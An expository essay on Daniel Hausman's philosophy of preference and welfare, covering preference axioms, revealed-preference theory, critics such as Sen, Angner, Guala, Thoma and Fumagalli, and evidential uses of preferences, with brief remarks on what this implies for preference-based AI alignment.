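# Daniel Hausman on preference and welfare, and what follows for aligning AI with human preferences

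## What Hausman means by a preference

Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) is a short book about what economists mean by preferences and how preferences bear on a person's welfare. Hausman is an American philosopher of economics who taught for many years at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and co-founded the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. He wrote the book about economics, but AI developers now rely on human preferences too. Whether giving people what they prefer does them good is an important question for both groups.

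Preference-based alignment is the effort to make an AI system act well by having it learn and satisfy human preferences. In a common procedure, people compare two of the system's replies and pick the better one. These comparisons are elicited preferences, meaning preferences that people state when asked. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score new replies, and then train the system to produce replies that score higher. Expecting good behaviour from this procedure involves assumptions about what the comparisons record and what satisfying preferences achieves. Hausman's account bears on both assumptions, but it comes from a book about economics, so its application to AI is an inference.

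In his preface, Hausman describes mainstream economics as holding that an agent ranks the alternatives and chooses the highest-ranked one that constraints such as prices and availability allow. The ranking also measures how well off the agent is, so getting a higher-ranked alternative makes the agent better off. Positive economics, which explains and predicts, uses the ranking to account for choices. Normative economics, which assesses outcomes and policies, tries to move people up the ranking by satisfying their preferences. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even hears of it. Hausman accepts, with revisions, the use of the ranking to explain choice. He rejects it as a definition of welfare, meaning what is good for a person for its own sake, though he thinks preferences can be evidence of welfare.

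Part I of the book covers preferences in positive economics, including decision theory and game theory. Part II covers welfare, and Part III draws on psychology to discuss how people form their preferences and how they ought to. Hausman describes himself as looking over the shoulders of social scientists, and he thinks better of what economists do than of what they say about it. So he works out what preferences would have to be for economists' models to work, rather than taking their definitions of preference at face value.

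### The axioms and the utility function

Hausman finds five axioms in economic practice. Textbooks usually state only the first two, but he argues that economists rely on the other three whenever they apply the theory. The notation x ≽ y means "the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them".

1. Completeness: for any two alternatives x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
2. Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
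3. Context independence: how the agent ranks x against y does not change from one setting to another, or with what else is on offer.
4. Stability: the ranking stays largely the same over the period that the economist wants to explain or predict.
5. Choice determination: among the alternatives that agents believe to be available, they choose one that they rank at the top.

Nobody satisfies the axioms exactly, and Hausman grants that there are "counterexamples galore". He treats the axioms as idealisations that are close enough to the truth in some settings. For example, a car buyer with a shortlist may know all the cars on it, rank them consistently for the few weeks that matter, and buy the highest-ranked one she can afford. A preference has to be the sort of thing the axioms could be true of, but the axioms don't define preference, since someone with gaps in her ranking still has preferences.

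Context independence causes the most trouble. In a later restatement, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023), Hausman remarks that he has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer as such. His preference depends on whether he is having breakfast or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon. The things he ranks must therefore be whole states of the world, described with everything that matters to him. But this lets anyone satisfy transitivity by redescribing the options. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which violates transitivity. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different things, x₁ and x₂, then Jack merely prefers x₁ to y, y to z, and z to x₂, and the violation is gone. To prevent this, Hausman turns to the philosopher John Broome, who would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational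 to prefer one to the other. But then a theory of rational choice needs a view about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms alone do not supply.

Economists summarise a ranking with a utility function, which Hausman explains using a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down a finite set of alternatives, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. If her preferences are complete, every alternative has a line, and if they are also transitive, none has more than one. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function u, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Any strictly increasing function of u represents Jill's preferences just as well, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 900, 5, −2 give the same information about them. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1959 that a continuous utility function exists for much larger sets of alternatives,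 given completeness, transitivity and some technical conditions.

Utility numbers indicate only how a person ranks the options. They do not measure pleasure or usefulness, and in this ordinal theory the size of the gap between two numbers has no meaning. Jill takes the banana over the apple because she prefers it, for whatever reason, not because it contains more utility. To say that she "maximises utility" means only that she ranks no option she believes feasible above the one she takes.

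### Total evaluations, and Sen's objection

In the book's opening chapter, *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman separates four uses of "prefer". His dog Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense of enjoying it more. Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another in the sense of judging it better. Critics who say that affirmative action involves racial preferences mean that it favours some applicants. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know which she chooses. Hausman argues that preferences in economics are judgments like Thatcher's. He says they are "for the most part, and should be, total comparative evaluations", and adds that they are subjective.

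The most important word in Hausman's definition is "total". A total ranking takes in every consideration a person judges relevant, while a partial evaluation ranks things in one respect only. Jill, for example, can rank her options by her own enjoyment or by how much they would benefit her uncle. Hausman also imagines Thatcher objecting to state health care on ideological grounds while favouring a stronger National Health Service on political ones. She has to settle the conflict between these two partial evaluations before she has a total ranking.

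An overall evaluation falls between the two, and is what people often mean by "preference" in everyday speech. It includes many considerations but leaves out some that affect choice, such as moral commitments. Suppose Jill has promised to help a friend move house but would much rather stay in bed. Most people would say that she prefers to stay in bed but goes anyway. In Hausman's usage, her ranking already includes the promise because it matters to her, so if she goes knowing that she could have stayed, she prefers to go.

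This sounds odd, but the fifth axiom requires it. Suppose Jill's ranking left out the promise. Then on moving day she would knowingly pass over a higher-ranked option, staying in bed, and the ranking would not have determined her choice. More generally, if preferences are to determine choices once beliefs and constraints are given, anything else that influences choices must do so by influencing preferences. The argument depends on accepting that axiom, and Hausman presents totality as a modelling decision that economists have made. He thinks it is sensible for predicting behaviour but very poor for understanding how people deliberate.

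Preferences in this sense need not be self-interested. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win back the Senate while knowing, correctly, that the result will not affect her own interests. A total ranking also need not be a good one. It may be "carefully thought out, or parts might rest on mere whim", and the person may abandon it after thinking again. Jill might be ignorant of important facts or careless in looking for them. Her ranking is still total because it covers everything she finds relevant, even if she overlooks much that matters.

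The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen prefers to keep several concepts of preference. According to the economist Koen Decancq's review *Taking Preferences Seriously* (2013), Sen found two central meanings in economics, a ranking by expected advantage and a representation of choice, and warned against confusing them. He argued that having several concepts guards against too simple a view of how people evaluate and choose. Sen also holds that people sometimes choose against their preferences. He distinguishes sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where one acts for another's sake without that effect. His example of commitment is lowering the window shade on a plane so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game.

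Hausman answers that an observer who thinks Sen acted against his preferences has misdescribed the options. On Hausman's view, Sen most prefers to lower the shade, given that he accepts the norms of courtesy. Aki Lehtinen does not find this persuasive in a mostly friendly review, *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (2013). Lehtinen points out that Sen was not confused about his own options, and that Hausman's reply works only for someone who already takes preferences to be total.

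Hausman's better argument comes from game theory. If the payoffs in a game leave out some of what moves the players, no one can deduce from the game what they will do. Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should include everything that moves the players, but he argues that preferences and beliefs still don't settle the outcome without a solution concept, a rule that picks out which strategies the players will adopt, and that commitment might enter there. Both sides say that courtesy moved Sen on the plane, but they disagree about whether to count it as part of his preferences. Counting it, as Hausman does, makes prediction simpler, but it also combines a person's duties and tastes in a single ranking, which makes the ranking harder to read as a record of what is good for that person.

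### How much thinking an evaluation takes

Unlike desires, preferences are comparative. Hausman notes that a person can desire both of two alternatives but cannot prefer both. Preferring requires weighing one thing against another, so he regards preferences as closer to judgements than desires are.

The philosopher and economist Erik Angner thinks this makes preferences far too intellectual. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), he rejects both halves of Hausman's thesis, that economists use this concept and that they are right to. Angner reads Hausman as committing economists to a particular theory of how preferences arise, in which people survey their many partial evaluations and combine them through a long series of mental operations. He argues that cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that people do this, and that practising economists don't model them as doing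 it. The economists who built the post-war theory treated preferences as primitives and refused to say where they came from. Angner thinks economics needs no explicit definition of preference, though he credits Hausman with articulating a useful model of the theory.

Hausman replied in 2024, conceding that some of his wording invited this reading but rejecting it. He agrees that a complete and transitive ranking of everything would take superhuman calculation. He therefore regards the axioms as idealisations, and says there is no theory of how people achieve such a ranking because they don't achieve one. He now writes that calling preferences evaluations means only that they are rankings that influence choices, whatever their source and however unreasonable they may be. He accepts Angner's account of what the post-war economists intended, but denies that they settled the question, because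 their models required subjective preferences whatever the economists said about them.

That answers the charge about calculation, but it gives up part of the original idea. In 2012 Hausman described a comparative evaluation as a judgement that one thing is better than another in some respect. A ranking that influences choice need not involve such a judgement, and could come from habit or mood.

### Why choices do not define preferences

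Preferences are subjective in that they rank alternatives as the person understands them, so they depend on the person's beliefs. This dependence is the main obstacle for revealed-preference theory, the view that actual or hypothetical choices define preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson began the programme in 1938, hoping to free economics from a utility that no one could measure. Lukas Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), distinguishes three meanings of the term: a research programme for deriving utility functions from choices, a claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and a claim that preferences are only patterns of choice. Hausman mainly disputes the last. He can accept that choices are evidence of preferences when the person's beliefs are known.

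Francesco Guala's *Preferences* (2019) gives a counterexample to the view that choice defines preference. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. In the version Hausman uses, Tony is wrong and both restaurants are open, so the two men make the same choice from the same options despite having opposite preferences. Hausman's own example in the book, which Decancq quotes, is Romeo. He could elope with Juliet, but he takes the poison because he believes she is dead. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to life with her.

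An economist can infer preferences from choices by adding information about beliefs. But beliefs are mental states of the kind that the original programme hoped to do without, and inferring them from behaviour requires knowing the person's preferences. Guala calls this a circle with no satisfactory way out. The point extends beyond economics, since a person rating AI replies can be in Tony's position. If she picks a reply because she wrongly believes it is accurate, her choice alone does not show what she prefers.

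Games provide a separate argument that people's preferences extend beyond the options they can choose. Suppose the first player's move determines which outcomes the second player can choose among. To move sensibly, she has to rank outcomes that only he can bring about. She also has to work out what he would do at branches that her move will close off, where he will never get to reveal his preferences. If people had preferences only among their own options, neither player would have the preferences this reasoning requires, and there would be no game to analyse. Similarly, a voter chooses a ballot paper, not the winner, but her preference about the winner explains her choice.

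Without such preferences over outcomes, explanations of choice become empty, because the answer to "why did David choose x?" is always that he preferred x. Hausman therefore distinguishes final preferences, which rank the actions open to a person, from what Decancq's review calls distal preferences, which rank the properties and consequences of those actions. Distal preferences and beliefs together explain final preferences. Beck adds that economists use preferences to explain what causes choices, and a choice cannot cause itself.

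The most developed recent defence of the opposing view is the philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, on which economists should describe a person's options as that person sees them, but can still treat preference as choice among those options. On this approach, Tony never chose Bella Napoli over an open Vesuvio, so his choice is no evidence that he prefers Bella Napoli.

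In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma challenges the idea that the preferences in decision theory are the attitudes people cite in ordinary explanations of behaviour. Those attitudes are coarse, such as wanting some coffee. The preferences in decision theory have very finely described objects, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have mental attitudes towards things described so finely, even when they choose intentionally and for good reasons. She would rather leave the psychology behind choices unspecified. Some choices come from habit or impulse and others from long deliberation, and the same theory applies to rats and pigeons, so economists gain generality by not committing themselves to any of these mechanisms.

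Hausman answered both arguments in 2024. He argues that if the options at the pizzerias include what each man believes, Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody can tell what either one chose by watching them. He also says that actual choices are no more fine-grained than attitudes, and that context independence is an idealisation whether preferences are choices or attitudes. For example, if a person drinks coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, an observer with a theory of when she drinks tea will still be surprised by what she drinks when she has a sore throat.

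Hausman objects most strongly to defining preference as choice. If preference means actual choice, then someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade either has no preference between them or has one by default, depending on the exact definition, and both results are absurd. If it means hypothetical choice, then to say that someone has a preference is to say that she is disposed to choose a certain way if she comes to believe she has the choice. Hausman calls that disposition a mental state. Beck answers the black-box argument differently, by appealing to functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, whatever mechanism fills that role, so they too can treat preferences as mental while leaving the mechanism open.

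Thoma's revision protects the theory from the pizzeria example, since she never needs to say that Tony prefers Bella Napoli. But it brings in beliefs and hypothetical choices. The revised theory is therefore some distance from Samuelson's hope of inferring preferences from behaviour alone, and in practice rather close to Hausman's view.

### Committees, animals and robots

Guala agrees with Hausman that preferences are not choices, but denies that they must be mental. He calls them belief-dependent dispositions, a phrase he borrows from Hausman's book. When we call salt soluble, we say that it will dissolve in water but not how, and different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Tony, for example, once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza. On Guala's account, his preference stays the same even though he avoids the pizza first out of a gut feeling, then because he remembers being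 ill, and eventually from habit.

Some of these mechanisms are not psychological in any useful sense. Guala imagines a hiring committee of three that votes by majority on pairs of candidates. One member ranks them Smith, Jones, Brown; another Brown, Smith, Jones; the third Jones, Brown, Smith. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one, so the committee's preferences form a cycle even though each member's are consistent. A single car buyer can form the same cycle by comparing three cars on comfort, speed and price and always choosing the one that wins on two of the three. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, but the committee's comes from its voting rules, and only changing those rules will remove it. Economists also apply choice theory to households, and biologists apply it to mice that work for different kinds of water and to hermit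 crabs, which give up a poor shell more readily than a good one when given electric shocks. Guala assigns the study of these mechanisms to different disciplines: "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

Hausman finds this compelling. He accepts that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, with a different causal basis from ours, and concludes that his own account covers only human preferences. This restriction does little harm to preference-based alignment, because the system is supposed to learn people's preferences. But we cannot use his account to determine whether an AI system has preferences of its own.

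## Hausman's case against defining welfare as preference satisfaction

Using a person's preference ranking to measure how well off she is depends on the constitutive view, which holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of preferences. On this view, x is better for a person than y because she prefers x to y. Someone can believe that people usually prefer what is good for them without believing that their preferring it makes it good. In the book's seventh chapter, *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman cites the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who consider one policy better for an individual than another if and only if the individual would choose it.

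Pach's *The Evidential Solution?* (2020), a student thesis on Hausman's argument, gives the example of Daniel, who prefers that Rotterdam build a bridge rather than a tunnel. A preference can be satisfied without the person feeling satisfied, so on the constitutive view Daniel is better off once the city builds the bridge, even if he feels nothing when he sees it.

Philosophers usually compare this view with two others. On mental-state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain experiences, such as pleasure or happiness. On objective-list theories, they are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they prefer them. Both specify what is good for people, while the constitutive view leaves that to each person's preferences. This appeals to economists, who would rather not tell others how to live. It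 also appeals to Hausman, according to Weig's *Hausman's Evidential View of Preferences* (2019), another student thesis. He thinks that philosophers agree too little about which mental states are good, that people's reports of their feelings are hard to compare, and that it is unclear who should write the list. So his aim in rejecting the constitutive view is not to replace it with either of the others.

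### Caring about more than one's own good

Hausman opens *Preferences, Welfare, and Normative Economics*, the part of the book on welfare, by remarking that people often prefer what is bad for them and that it takes "no philosophical acumen" to notice. He had already made the case with the economist Michael McPherson. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and McPherson treat both of the factual premises below as obvious. The argument runs as follows:

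1. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, then whenever a person prefers x to y, x is better for her than y.
2. People's preferences are not always self-interested, so a person can prefer x to y although x is no better for her, or is worse.
3. Even when people care only about their own interests, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them.
4. Therefore welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

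Whether welfare can be defined as preference satisfaction depends largely on what "prefer" means. If preferring x meant expecting more benefit from it, people would by definition prefer what they believed was better for them, and their preferences would match their welfare whenever those beliefs were correct. But economists do not use the word that way. If preferences were overall evaluations, which leave out moral commitments, Jill would always be worse off for keeping a promise she would rather break. Hausman objects that doing the right thing should not always be bad for people, even if it may not always be good for them. He concludes that anyone who defines welfare as preference satisfaction must mean total preferences, which cover everything a person considers relevant, including other people's good, moral commitments and distant events. A person's ranking can therefore differ greatly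 from what is good for her.

Self-sacrifice is the clearest counterexample. In *On Sense and Preference*, James Fanciullo observes that someone may prefer to suffer a harm in another person's place. If she does suffer it, her preference is satisfied and she is worse off. If a defender replied that she must be better off in some deeper sense, because she got what mattered most to her, it would follow by definition that nobody could sacrifice her own good by doing what she most preferred.

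Hausman's example of Abigail, a voter, is a weaker counterexample. She wants a Republican Senate although it will not affect her interests. In another version, she wants the Republicans to win even though she believes a Democratic majority would be better for her. Her preference is not confused, but a defender of the definition might answer that the success of a cause she cares about is part of her good. Many politically active people would say the same of themselves.

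That answer is harder to give about the stranger in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone meets a sick stranger and hopes that she recovers. She does, but the person who hoped for it never hears of her again. On the constitutive view, her recovery makes that person's life go better, although it changes nothing in that life. In Pach's version, which uses the bridge, Daniel is now a student in Groningen and never visits Rotterdam. On a train he meets an old woman who longs for a bridge with a view, and she persuades him to want it too. Years later the city builds it, and he never finds out. The old woman has clearly gained something, but it is hard to say what Daniel has gained.

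### False beliefs

Restricting the theory to self-interested preferences would remove all these cases, but people also make mistakes about their own interests. Pach reports Hausman and McPherson's example of a believer who makes sacrifices throughout his life because he expects a reward in the next one. His motive is entirely self-interested. If there is no afterlife, he got the life of sacrifice he preferred and was worse off for it.

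The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends actual preferences by arguing that satisfying an ill-informed preference often frustrates the same person's weightier preferences, so that her welfare falls on balance. Hausman's own account of preference suggests a similar reply, though he does not make it. The believer's distal preference is for a happy afterlife, and he prefers sacrifice only because he thinks it will bring one. He never gets that outcome, so he need not be better off under a theory that counts only preferences over outcomes. The argument from false belief is therefore most damaging to economists who measure welfare by what people choose or would pay for, since mistakes about consequences affect both directly.

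Preferences also change. At three, Hausman's son considered driving a gravel truck for a living, but later he did not want to. If Daniel moves across Rotterdam after the city picks a site for a bridge, he may no longer want it there. A natural reason to go by his present preference is that he now knows more about his life. As Pach points out, anyone who gives that reason is treating something other than the preference itself as important for welfare.

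Defining welfare as preference satisfaction runs into trouble even when the person isn't obviously ignorant of anything. Pach discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,000 settings above zero. Each week he may go up one setting, which adds an almost unnoticeable amount of pain, and collect €10,000. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on to the top. By then he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. If each preferred step made him better off, setting 1,000 would have to be better for him than setting 0, yet he prefers setting 0.

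### Counting only informed preferences

Many philosophers accept these objections to actual preferences and revise the theory to count only informed preferences, which Hausman calls "laundered." Richard Arneson, for example, equates welfare with the satisfaction of a person's ideally rational, self-regarding preferences. These are the preferences she would have on her own behalf after deliberating at length, calmly, with all the relevant information and without errors of reasoning. This view is attractive because it lets us judge each person's welfare by her own corrected preferences, even when people have conflicting ideas of the good life.

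Economists can then argue that welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, that actual preferences are often close to informed ones, and that satisfying actual preferences therefore usually makes people better off. This definition of welfare handles many of the earlier cases. The believer would not make his sacrifices if he knew there was no afterlife, and the self-torturer might stop early if he thought through what the top setting would be like. Abigail's vote and the stranger's recovery no longer count toward welfare because they do not concern the person's own interests. Hausman and McPherson grant that corrected preferences resolve "most of the difficulties" with actual ones.

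The approximation is often poor. Weig mentions people who borrow from a dubious lender on terms they do not understand, and notes that poverty and lack of education often keep people from choosing well. But Hausman's main objection would apply even if the approximation were perfect. He and McPherson argue that a person's preferring x to y does not make x better for her, whatever conditions one places on the preference. Pach calls the assumption that it does the "fundamental mistake" they find in the theory.

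Defining welfare as the satisfaction of informed, rational preferences is not enough because, as Fanciullo points out, a perfectly rational person might still choose to accept harm for someone else's sake. The theorist therefore has to count only self-regarding preferences. If a self-regarding preference is any preference about oneself, the definition still includes a preference to harm oneself. If it is a preference for what is good for oneself, the definition is circular, because it uses the idea of a person's good to pick out the preferences that are supposed to define that good.

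Fanciullo instead distinguishes things that genuinely attract us from things we are merely disposed to do, such as visiting the dentist. He thinks preferences based on genuine attraction are closely connected with welfare, while preferences in the broader sense are closely connected with choice. This distinction explains why a grudging act of duty need not benefit the person who performs it. It is less helpful in explaining the case of the stranger on the train, since one can wholeheartedly hope that she recovers.

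Hausman's objection also concerns why correcting preferences helps. One explanation is that people judge their own good better when they are calm and know the facts. This implies that their good is already there to be judged, much as better evidence makes a jury's verdict more reliable without making the defendant guilty. A defender of the constitutive view can reply that corrections remove mistakes about means and consequences, leaving what the person really wants, which is her good. This is a fair answer where the correction supplies missing facts, but it does not explain why a theorist should discard a preference for a stranger's recovery that rests on no mistake.

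Another difficulty is deciding what full information includes. Sarch, who also criticises Hausman and McPherson's own alternative, argues that such theories tell us little if the required information includes the true theory of welfare. They would then say only that a person is well off when she gets what she would want if she knew what being well off was. If the information instead covers only ordinary facts, such as the pay, hours and health risks of a job, she could know them all and still misjudge how much each matters for her good. The constitutive theorist will deny that this second kind of error exists, because on her view no fact about a person's good is independent of what that person prefers once informed. The dilemma therefore won't persuade a committed defender, but she must then say that people can be wrong about what matters in their lives only by getting other facts wrong.

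### Fumagalli's defence

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli (2025) defends the version of the theory based on informed preferences, not actual ones, and calls the version based on ideal preferences untenable. Ideal preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. Critics object that such a being would differ so much from the actual person that its wants would have little to do with her good. Informed preferences, as Fumagalli defines them, require much less. They are those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement about her options. Information and consistency come in degrees, and how much of each she needs may vary with the choice.

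Fumagalli's version does not require preferences to be fully informed, which would include knowing the true theory of welfare. But it leaves room for error, since he allows incompletely informed and partly inconsistent preferences to count.

Fumagalli also answers critics who doubt that people have informed preferences to satisfy. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who correct preferences assume a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent wishes are hidden by psychological error. Fumagalli replies that economists can test preferences for information and consistency without any theory of how people form them. He points to a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which treats one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is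 available. If choices change with something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, the method doesn't rank the options unless someone has demonstrably misunderstood them. Where a person's willingness to pay shifts in this way, economists can still put upper and lower bounds on it. This is a good answer to the worry that informed preferences are a fiction, but Hausman's objection is different. He grants that people have such preferences and asks why welfare should consist in satisfying them.

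Fumagalli answers that objection by distinguishing fundamental from intermediate constituents of welfare. Both are good for a person in themselves, not merely as means, but an intermediate constituent is good for her because of its relation to a fundamental one. A defender of the preference view can therefore agree that friendship is good for Ann in itself, and add that it is good for her because her informed preferences favour it. Pointing to friendship, health or enjoyment then doesn't refute the view. Fumagalli also allows that satisfying a preference may sometimes contribute to welfare through the pleasure of knowing about it. That would fit the case of the old woman on her bridge, but it doesn't settle whether Daniel gains anything when he never hears the news.

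Fumagalli does not try to settle such cases. He observes that many others are uncontroversial, since people often know whether they got what they wanted and often want things that concern their own lives. He thinks the disputed cases are hard mostly because welfare is complicated, and that changing theories would not remove them. He has a point, since every theory of welfare has awkward cases, and having them does not show that a theory is false. A mental-state theorist, for instance, has to explain why a man who is happy because he wrongly believes he is healthy seems worse off than an equally happy man who is right.

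But Hausman needs only one genuine counterexample, because the constitutive view is a claim about what welfare is in every case. The uncontroversial cases, in which preference and welfare go together, do not decide the matter, because we would expect the same if preferences merely indicated what is good for people. Nor does Fumagalli's argument that well-informed, consistent preferences tend to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" when satisfied. Hausman can accept that tendency, and observing it without circularity requires a measure of the payoffs other than the preferences themselves.

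Fumagalli's defence therefore answers the premise about false belief best, at least where the mistakes are factual. The premise about non-self-interested preferences still stands, because a well-informed and consistent person can care about strangers, and Fumagalli allows other defenders of the view to disagree about what follows from this. He also shows how preference satisfaction could be the fundamental constituent of welfare while other things are good in themselves, but he gives much less reason to believe that it is.

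## When preferences are evidence of welfare

Hausman argues in the book's eighth chapter, *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), that economists can recommend policies because people prefer them, even if satisfying a preference does not in itself make a person better off. They can treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), he argues that this evidence is the best reason for policy to respond to preferences. When preferences are poor evidence of welfare, he sees little reason to satisfy them.

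Hausman and McPherson hold that preferences are good evidence of welfare only when people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists true beliefs about the available options as a separate condition, and illustrates all three conditions with a drink containing arsenic. One person drinks it because she does not know that arsenic is deadly. Another knows that it will kill her but, in a fragile emotional state, wrongly judges that death would be good for her. A third understands what will happen, and drinks it because only her death will convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply of millions. All three prefer to drink, but their preferences do not indicate that drinking is good for them. In ordinary life, people more often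 misjudge because something irrelevant, such as the layout of a menu, distorts their preferences.

The view does not depend on what welfare is, because the conditions refer to a person's good without specifying what it consists of. If welfare is pleasure, someone who judges her own good well is a good judge of what will please her. If it is a list of goods such as health and friendship, she is a good judge of how to get those. Either way, her preferences indicate what is good for her as long as she is trying to benefit herself. This reasoning does not show how often the conditions hold, and critics doubt that anyone can find out without a theory of welfare.

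### How much one preference tells an observer

A small calculation makes the evidential view more precise. It is an illustration and not Hausman's. Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be the better one for Jill, and that she prefers the better one with probability r, whichever it is. An observer learns that she prefers A. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that A is better for her is now

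0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r.

Her preference therefore moves the probability from 0.5 to r.

| r | Probability that A is better, once Jill prefers A | What the observer should think |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | A is very probably better for her |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Her preference gives no information |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | B is probably better for her |

When r is 0.3, Jill's preference is informative, but the loan she prefers is probably the worse one. This could happen if she judged loans by the first payment and lenders gave their worst loans the lowest first payments. An observer who knew this would do better to give her the loan she ranked lower.

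On the constitutive view, A is better for Jill because she prefers it, so she cannot be wrong about whether it is better for her. If her actual preferences constitute her welfare, r is 1 by definition. A theorist who counts only informed preferences can allow that her actual preferences are sometimes wrong, but not her informed ones. On the evidential view, r depends on Jill and the kind of choice she faces, so it may be high when she chooses shoes and low when she chooses a pension.

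### What people would pay

Cost-benefit analysis is the main practical use of preferences as a measure of welfare. An analyst estimates the most each person who gains from a policy would pay for it, and the least each person who loses would accept in compensation. If the total for those who gain is larger than the total for those who lose, the policy has a positive net benefit. Hausman observes that people who want net benefit to influence public choices assume that net benefit indicates preferences and that preferences indicate welfare.

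The evidential view supports the second assumption where its conditions hold. A commuter who has used both a slow road and a fast one knows what the saved time is worth to her, so the toll she would pay is fair evidence that the fast road benefits her. The amount Abigail would give to help the Republicans win the Senate is poor evidence of her own good, because she does not expect to benefit. A resident who has never heard of a chemical's risks might pay nothing to remove it, and her unwillingness to pay would also be poor evidence.

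Even when people judge their own welfare correctly, adding up what they would pay can misstate how much they would gain overall. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, imagines two people considering a new television. Jones is rich and already has a good set, so he would gain little from another, but he would pay up to $1,000 for it. Smith is poor, has no television and would greatly enjoy one, but he would pay at most $75. Both judge correctly, since Jones is better off with the television than with $1,000 and Smith is better off with it than with $75. But an analyst who gave the television to whoever would pay more would give it to Jones, although Smith would gain more from it.

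Even when willingness to pay is good evidence of whether a person gains from a policy, it can therefore be poor evidence of how her gain compares with someone else's. The analyst could give Smith's dollars more weight, but neither man's ranking indicates how much more. Hausman and McPherson describe their position as a partial defence of welfare economics and call cost-benefit analysis's claims to promote welfare "tenuous". Hausman also notes that most economists would admit that freedom, rights and justice matter in assessing a policy. These considerations could count against a policy even if its net benefit measured welfare perfectly.

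### Framing, ownership and adaptation

In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), Hausman argues that behavioural economics undermines economists' habit of deferring to people's preferences about what is good for them. Behavioural economics studies how people's choices depart from the standard economic model, and one of its main findings is that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice, rather than consulting a ranking they already have.

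In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) gives the example of Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian who is unlikely to order a steak. But if a Chinese restaurant offers several vegetarian dishes she doesn't know, her ranking of them might depend on the time of day, the company or the font on the menu. Her choice among the dishes may reflect little more than such circumstances, whereas her refusal of steak expresses something lasting about her.

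The same thing happens in more important decisions, such as whether to save for retirement. Many employees join a retirement plan if their employer enrols them automatically but stay out if they have to sign up. If the default alone determines whether an employee enrols, her enrolment is no evidence of whether saving is good for her, because she would have enrolled either way. Hausman allows that other employees have firm preferences that the default does not affect. So an employee who opts out usually provides better evidence than one who does nothing, because she had to act against the default.

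Ownership also affects preferences. Hausman mentions that people value a coffee mug about twice as much once someone has given it to them. Economists commonly attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose Jill would pay at most $3 for a mug but, once she owned it, would not sell it for less than $6. Given a choice between the mug and $4, she would take the money if she didn't already own the mug, but keep the mug if she did. Unless owning the mug changes how much good it does her, one of those preferences doesn't reflect what is better for her. Cost-benefit analysts face the same difficulty when valuing a park, because residents may demand far more to give it up than they would have paid to create it.

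Framing and loss aversion produce inconsistent choices that an economist can detect. Adaptation is harder to notice because it can produce steady preferences. Hersch cites Sen's examples of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, each of whom might judge that life is going well. Someone in such a position may learn to want only what she can get. She could then rank her options consistently, however they were described, and still prefer much less than would be good for her.

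### Paternalism without "true" preferences

If people always chose what was best for them, nobody could improve their lives by interfering with their choices. Once economists accept that people make systematic mistakes, Hausman says, they have to judge paternalistic policies on their merits. To do that, they need a standard for calling a choice a mistake.

Mistakes that come from false beliefs are easy to explain. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude wants to drink wine that she does not know is poisoned. Correcting her belief is enough to show that drinking it was a mistake by her own preferences. In such cases, Hausman thinks an economist can sensibly "clean up" a person's existing preference ranking, and that there is room for policies that persuade or even coerce people. His example is resistance to COVID-19 vaccination based on false beliefs, where the policies would also protect others.

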